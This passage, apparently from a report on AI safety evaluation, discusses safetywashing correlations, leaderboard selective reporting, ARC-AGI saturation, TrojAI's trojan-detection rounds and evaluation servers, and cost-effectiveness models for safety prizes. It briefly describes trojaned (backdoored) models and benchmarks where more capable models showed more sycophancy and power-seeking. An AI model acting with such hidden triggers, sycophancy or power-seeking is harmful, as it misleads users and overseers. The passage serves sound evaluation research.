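TrojAI's teams at least worked on detecting trojans, but on some other safety benchmarks a company can climb the rankings without doing any safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is.

They first combined 12 tests of general ability into one score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the tests to capture the largest shared difference between the models. Then they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed:

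correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. If there are five models and the two rankings differ only in the order of second and third place, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

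| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
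| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

For the first four benchmarks, a developer could expect a better safety score just from training a larger model. More capable models may really be more truthful, but such a leaderboard can't show whether safety research contributed. The negative figures mean that more capable models behaved worse, so those benchmarks measure something that ordinary progress wasn't fixing in 2024. These figures could change with later models, as several inverse scaling trends did.

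A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a meaningless test would have one too. Benchmark builders also can't control how others use their work. BBQ Disambiguated, a set of questions about bias, has a correlation of 76.8% and was meant only as a comparison for a harder set, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety measure.

What a leaderboard measures depends partly on whether it ranks models or methods. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its answers, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. It is far more useful for comparing methods on a single model, where differences in general ability can't decide the result. TrojAI gave every team the same models to examine, so its ranking largely avoided this problem. SafeBench tried to avoid it through its entry rules. The Center for AI Safety,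 where several of the paper's authors worked, ran SafeBench.

### Selective reporting and weak comparisons

A leaderboard can also mislead because of what entrants don't disclose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined undisclosed private testing behind public rankings. It showed that the practice benefits a handful of model providers, according to *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026).

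Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. If the company publishes only the best result, that score will on average be about 15 points too high. A rival that tests and publishes only one version will usually look worse, even if its model is just as good. Organisers can prevent this by publishing every score or by testing the chosen version again on new questions.

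Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 papers that had re-examined results across machine learning, looking for recurring faults. They separate faults within a single benchmark from the question of whether progress on it carries over to other problems. Weak comparisons were a frequent fault within benchmarks, because researchers tuned their own method more carefully than the older one.

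Researchers can publish papers on a shared task for years, each reporting an improvement, and still make little progress overall. When recommendation researchers properly tuned matrix factorisation, the method that the Netflix Prize made famous, it beat all the newer methods they compared it with. In document search, a method from 2004 was better than every neural network approach developed up to 2019. In research on adversarial examples, stopping the standard training method early worked about as well as newer defences.

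Liao and colleagues also found that long reuse of test sets had caused little or no overfitting on the image benchmarks that Hardt discusses, the Netflix Prize, and more than 100 Kaggle contests. The evidence comes mostly from classification tasks and predates today's language models.

### How quickly ARC-AGI wore out

ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, shows how fast a benchmark can now saturate. It isn't a safety benchmark, but it has had repeated prize contests since 2020. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other.

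François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. The winner of a $20,000 contest in 2020 solved about 20% of its private puzzles, and the best score in the 2024 contest, which offered more than $1 million, was 53.5%. A harder version followed in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it that May. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and the winner scored 24%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

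The third version replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that at launch people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. Mowshowitz gives the later results in two posts from November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

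| Date | System | Test set-up | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading AI models | Launch evaluation | Below 1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

A model thus reached the maximum score within eight months. The standard set-up still separates the best models, but the adapted one leaves no room for improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also differ by 30 points, which shows that a score is hard to interpret without knowing the set-up. Similarly, on the second version, extra software around Gemini 3 Pro raised its score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

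The scoring rule mattered a great deal even before the launch. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an untrained program used in a preview contest. The program mapped the game states it had seen and explored them systematically. It solved a median of 30 of 52 levels and came third, well ahead of agents built on leading language models. The full benchmark compares the number of moves with a human's, which penalises programs that try everything.

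Some of the progress on the first two versions of ARC-AGI may have come from overfitting, although the official test puzzles were private. Without seeing the private set, a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC-AGI's colours, even though the prompt didn't include that mapping. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training. They can't tell whether any overfitting was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

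We can't use ARC-AGI to judge whether research continues after prize money ends, because the prizes continued. But it does show that a benchmark that attracts thousands of teams may need replacing within a year or two. Lotfi and colleagues cite Akhtar and others' 2026 study of 60 language-model benchmarks, which found that saturation is now normal.

### The case for time-limited competitions

If benchmarks stop being useful this quickly, organisers might do better to run short contests with new data each time. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, drawing on their experience of running Kaggle. They think the usual ways of testing AI are inadequate for models that can produce almost any output and often have no single right answer to aim for. With new tasks and a fixed deadline, every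 entrant faces the same questions before the answers can spread, and a leak after the contest closes can't change who won.

ARC-AGI supports Sculley and colleagues' concern about old data. However, they acknowledge that Kaggle's own contests have had leaks, so a deadline doesn't guarantee a clean test. They also concede that reusing test sets has caused little overfitting in the past. Their case is therefore much stronger for language models, which may have been trained on the test data, than for the image classifiers on RobustBench.

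TrojAI's rounds used fresh data and worked much like a series of short contests. Teams didn't overfit to the hidden models, but many detectors failed on models from another round. A contest's results can accurately show who was best at one task in one month without showing whether anyone is closer to solving the general problem.

One-time contests also have the practical drawback that someone who has a better idea a year after the deadline can't compare it fairly with the winners unless the organisers release the test or agree to score it. If they do either, they are running a benchmark again, with the same risk of leaks.

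### Ideas whose value appears later

Lotfi and colleagues make the more basic objection that some ideas become valuable only years later, often for a purpose their inventors never imagined, and that a field which judges work by benchmark scores will abandon many of them too early. This objection applies to scored contests as well as standing benchmarks.

The main example is neural networks. Around 2000, a rival method called support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the day, and researchers moved to it. The LSTM, a type of network for handling sequences, came out in 1997 and received little attention for about a decade before it powered voice assistants. Neural translation also existed in 1997, but statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s.

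All of these ideas survived, so they show only that benchmarks may delay an idea. Lotfi and colleagues accept that nobody can identify the ideas we lost, and compare the problem to protecting species before we know which ones we'll need. We think this is a reasonable argument for variety, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend. The delays also have another explanation. Neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 2000, so sensible researchers might have preferred the rival method even without a benchmark. The field then returned to neural networks in 2012 because of results on a benchmark, ImageNet.

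Their argument is more convincing for safety. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is judging, but people still have to agree on what "aligned" or "interpretable" should mean. If a leaderboard appears before they do, researchers may settle on whichever definition is easiest to score. This may have happened when research on eliciting latent knowledge moved from worst-case guarantees to datasets.

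Ren and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They distrust verbal arguments about which research helps safety, and want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with general ability. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because some researchers can measure what a score tracks while others keep debating what it should track, as long as both kinds of work are funded.

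Benchmark work can produce ideas that nobody planned. TrojAI's detectors kept raising false alarms about clean models, and some of those models turned out to have "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned by accident. For instance, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize a cow. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger.

Contests can also pay for ideas separately from scores. ARC Prize 2025 gave $25,000 to the team with the highest score, 24%, and $50,000 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the best paper. Her tiny network scored 8% on the same version of the test. Judges thought its design was worth more than the top score, and Lotfi and colleagues would like to see more decisions of this kind.

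### Hidden data, new rounds and renewed tasks

Defenders of leaderboards can fairly reply that organisers have already fixed many of these faults. Testing on hidden models in TrojAI revealed that some detectors had only memorised the training set. At least one team moved towards more general methods because of the later rounds, and a second measure made it harder to gain by adjusting the answers. Most of the faults were discovered because the organisers had kept the entries and the models.

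The ARC Prize Foundation has gone further by changing the task itself. It concluded that keeping test puzzles secret isn't enough if they closely resemble the public ones, and that designers now have to make the two sets different in kind. It considers two of its games probably too alike if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Researchers can't directly compare scores on a renewed test with scores on the old version. A harder test also won't help if it measures the wrong thing. A tougher version of TruthfulQA could still reward general ability, and a TrojAI round with larger models could still leave out every trojan that works only half the time.

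TrojAI's organisers could have dealt with some of this by counting results on other rounds with the same kind of task towards a team's ranking from the start. Teams would then have had a reason to build detectors that worked on more than the latest set of models. The organisers' own comparison covered only image classification, because detectors built for one kind of task couldn't always run on rounds that used another.

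## What upkeep costs, and estimates of value for money

The organisers of an idea contest can stop work once they have judged the entries and paid the winners. When the AI Alignment Prize ended, its organisers had nothing left to maintain. The maintainers of a standing leaderboard have five jobs for as long as it stays open.

| Job | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|
| Hosting the data, rules and results | Newcomers can't find or download the material |
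| Running entries on hidden data | Nobody gets a score, because entrants don't have the test set |
| Checking results | Mistaken or inflated scores stay in the table |
| Answering entrants | Teams give up when their programs fail for reasons they can't see |
| Replacing worn-out tasks | Top scores bunch together, or entrants fit their methods to the test |

Maintainers can put off replacing test questions for years. After its 2024 contest, ARC Prize reported that the private test for the first version of ARC-AGI still had the same 100 puzzles as in 2019. Entrants had made about 10,000 attempts at them, enough to create a risk of overfitting. Teams in the original 2020 contest had together already solved 49% of the puzzles.

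Replacing old puzzles requires both writing new ones and checking that people can solve them. For the second version of ARC-AGI, Chollet and colleagues had between two and ten members of the public try each puzzle. Each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people.

### TrojAI's evaluation servers

NIST ran every TrojAI detector itself, which meant running outsiders' code on government computers. It did so because, as Reese and colleagues explain, teams that were sent the hidden models and asked for their answers could have assisted their detectors or even found the trojans by hand, when the aim was a detector that worked automatically. The teams would also have learned how the hidden trojans behaved.

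The evaluation machine had six graphics processors, each assigned to its own virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the others. Each virtual machine also had 10 processor cores, 128 GB of memory and a 4 TB drive. Four virtual machines ran official evaluations, and the other two ran "smoke tests", short trials on a little public data that let teams find bugs before making a full entry. NIST later replaced the six graphics processors with four newer ones.

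To enter, a team uploaded its packaged detector to Google Drive and shared it with NIST. A program at NIST checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each one to an idle virtual machine and ran the detector on the hidden models with no internet access. Then it updated the public leaderboard and sent the team its logs.

Each team had to wait a set time between submissions so that nobody could flood the servers. A waiting period also gives entrants fewer chances to fit a method to the hidden data by trial and error, as the entrant in the 2014 physics contest did with five submissions a day.

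These precautions made the servers slow to use. If a detector failed to start, its team had to wait for the next check, then for the run, and then for the next update before reading the error message. The delays may have discouraged some outsiders.

Reese and colleagues list 36 people on the programme's test and evaluation teams, 11 of them at NIST. Running one machine would take far fewer people, but these teams also built the datasets and studied the results. New rounds needed new models, and the models kept getting bigger. A language round in March 2021 had 2,664 models totalling 35 GB. The first round of large language models, in April 2024, had only 24 models but totalled 305 GB, so the average model was almost a thousand times larger. About 59% of the models the evaluators trained never appeared in a round.

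Some of this work could save other organisers money. NIST published the software that ran its servers, so the next organiser doesn't have to write it from scratch. Official entries also had to include a way to retrain the detector on a new set of similar models, which should keep the detectors usable after their round ends.

### Budgeting for the year after a contest

Marot and colleagues advise organisers who apply for funding to allow at least a year after the contest to reproduce the winning methods, hold workshops, write up the results and perhaps turn the contest into a benchmark. Organisers have to prepare for some of this before the deadline. In the last few days, they should send entrants a questionnaire about their methods, before the entrants move on. The rules should also require prizewinners to hand over their code, and Marot and colleagues warn that other entrants often won't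 bother.

Codabench, their platform, covers most of the hosting and the routine part of running entries. An organiser supplies the data, scoring code and a configuration file, and the platform runs each benchmark in its own isolated software environment so that others can reproduce the results. The organiser still has to check suspicious scores, answer questions and make new tasks. Free hosting also leaves a benchmark dependent on its platform. When CodaLab closed, the WILDS team had to move its files.

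Computing can be expensive if entrants submit programs instead of predictions. Richard, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Practical issues*, suggest that organisers may need to cap the number of entries, though they say cloud companies are fairly willing to donate computing time. They also break down the costs of L2RPN, a four-month contest on running an electricity grid, held in 2020 with 300 participants.

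| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Contest design and scientific expertise | €170,000 |
| Engineering | €120,000 |
| Producing and preparing the data | €70,000 |
| Prizes, travel and conference | €30,000 |

Prizes, travel and the conference made up only 8% of the €390,000. Most of the rest paid for things needed before anyone could enter, including a simulated grid. Once a funder has paid for those, it only has to decide whether another year of use is worth the upkeep.

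For a typical contest, Richard and colleagues allow 50 hours for analysing the results, 100 for reports, 100 for editing workshop papers and 10 for distributing prizes. The total of 260 hours is six and a half weeks of full-time work, much less than the year Marot and colleagues recommend. The two estimates may be compatible, since a small team could spread those hours over a year while it waits for entrants and reviewers. But Richard and colleagues don't list keeping a benchmark open as a task, so an organiser who budgeted from their list would have no money for upkeep.

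### The Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness model

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes a model that the Center for AI Safety uses to compare its programmes, including the Trojan Detection Challenge. The model measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The definition assumes that the scientist is of average ability among machine learning researchers, works at peak productivity, does the work now and stays in AI.

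The modellers adjust for any work that differs from this standard. They value a professor's time at ten times a scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's at a tenth. They consider research on trojans ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, so an average scientist who spends this year on trojans produces 10 units. They then calculate:

benefit = participants × (average units each produces with the programme − average units without it)

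cost-effectiveness = benefit ÷ cost in millions of dollars

The Trojan Detection Challenge cost $65,000 and had an estimated benefit of 26 units, which works out to 400 units per $1 million. The published figure is 390, presumably because the modellers did the division before rounding the benefit and cost.

| Programme | Cost | Benefit (units) | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
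| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical prize on power aversion | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Paying a scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a PhD student to study trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The hypothetical prize would reward work on making AI systems averse to gaining power. None of the benefits in the table was measured. The modellers call their assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone" and say that most came from a short moment of thought. They estimated how a programme changed people's research by asking people with experience of these programmes what they believed. They recommend that future studies compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group, much as Jin and colleagues did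 for scientific prizes.

### Assumptions that decide the ranking

The power aversion prize beats the Trojan Detection Challenge mainly because the modellers think its topic matters more. They assume that the scientists, professors and PhD students who enter the trojan contest already do half their research on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and the other half on topics with a relevance of 0.1. The average is 5.05. After the contest, 2% of their research moves to trojans:

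0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 = 5.15

These entrants therefore gain 4.95 in relevance while they work on the contest and 0.10 afterwards.

The modellers give power aversion a relevance of 100. If entrants had been doing nothing relevant before, they would gain 100 during the contest and 2 afterwards, both about 20 times as much as for trojans. That would explain almost all of the difference between 26 and 490 units. The comparison therefore reflects the Center's view of the two topics, and a funder can learn very little from it about how to design a prize. The modellers warn that two plausible views of relevance could lead to final benefits that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

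The estimates also depend heavily on participants' jobs. The Trojan Detection Challenge attracted a much larger share of engineers than the workshop. When the modellers adjusted for this, the estimate for the challenge fell from 1,800 units per $1 million to 690, while the estimate for the workshop rose from 3,100 to 6,500. Later adjustments changed both figures but left the workshop well ahead.

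We find the estimate for the social event hard to believe. At about $15 per person, its budget covers roughly 350 people, so each would have to produce an extra 0.4 units for the estimate to hold. The modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

The modellers also value research 20% less for each year of delay, because people who join a young field early can influence its direction. Work done five years from now counts for a third as much as work done today, and work done in ten years for about a tenth. Together with changes in productivity and the chance of leaving AI, this discount cut the figures for the challenge, the workshop and the social event about fourteenfold, but hardly changed their order. The discount would matter when comparing a standing leaderboard with a one-time contest, since much of a leaderboard's benefit comes late. Some people would reject it because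 they think the most useful safety work needs more advanced models than we have now.

### Adding later users to the estimate

The model covers 60 years from the start of a programme, so it includes what entrants do after a contest. It doesn't include work by anyone else. The estimated benefit would still be 26 units if a researcher who hadn't entered the Trojan Detection Challenge had used its models to make a discovery in 2025, or if the organisers had deleted everything on the last day of the contest.

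The costs stop early too. The challenge's budget consists of $12,000 in fixed costs, such as design time, and $53,000 in costs that vary with the number of entrants, including $50,000 for prizes. Prizes therefore account for 77% of the total, compared with 8% for prizes, travel and the conference at L2RPN. The difference may arise because models with trojans are much cheaper to produce than a simulated grid, or because the estimate omits some staff time and computing. If the true cost were twice as high, the challenge would produce 195 units per $1 million, only slightly more than hiring a scientist would.

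We can estimate the value of later use from the model's assumptions. Suppose that, two years after the contest, the released models led an average scientist at peak productivity to spend a year on trojans instead of something irrelevant to safety. That year would be worth 10 × 0.8², or 6.4 units. Four such scientist-years would add about 26 units and double the estimated benefit.

A funder could judge upkeep in the same way. If keeping a trojan leaderboard open cost $50,000 a year (an invented figure), a year of upkeep would have to produce 0.05 × 390, or 19.5 units, to match the original contest's value for money. Three scientist-years would be enough, but only if they would not have happened without the leaderboard, and most people who use a dataset on trojans were probably going to study trojans anyway.

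### What it costs to judge ideas

The Center's estimates don't include an essay contest. Apart from prizes, the main cost of one is the judges' time, which is easy to overlook if they already work for the organiser. The Alignment Research Center assessed 197 proposals in its contest on eliciting latent knowledge, and tried to think of a counterexample to each promising one. If assessment took an average of two hours per proposal, it would have taken 394 hours in total, or about ten weeks of one researcher's time.

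The judges' time is worth a lot on the Center for AI Safety's scale. In estimating the value of paying a scientist to study trojans, the modellers assumed the scientist had ten times the average ability. If the judges were that good and would otherwise have worked on something as relevant as trojans, their 394 hours would be worth about 20 units, nearly as much as the whole benefit of the Trojan Detection Challenge. Learning from the proposals may have made up for some of this, but most of them covered ideas the judges had already explored.

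An organiser can at least decide when this cost ends. The Alignment Research Center set a deadline for proposals and said only that it might consider late ones for a prize if they were promising.

The cost of judging rises with the number of entries, while much of the cost of a leaderboard is fixed, so a leaderboard is poor value when few people use it. If upkeep cost $50,000 a year and entries came from five papers, about as many as RobustBench's main track attracted annually after 2021, the leaderboard would cost $10,000 per paper. At that point the maintainers might do better to publish the hidden test set and the scoring program, close the leaderboard and let researchers test their own methods. They would lose the protection of hidden data but would pay only for storage.
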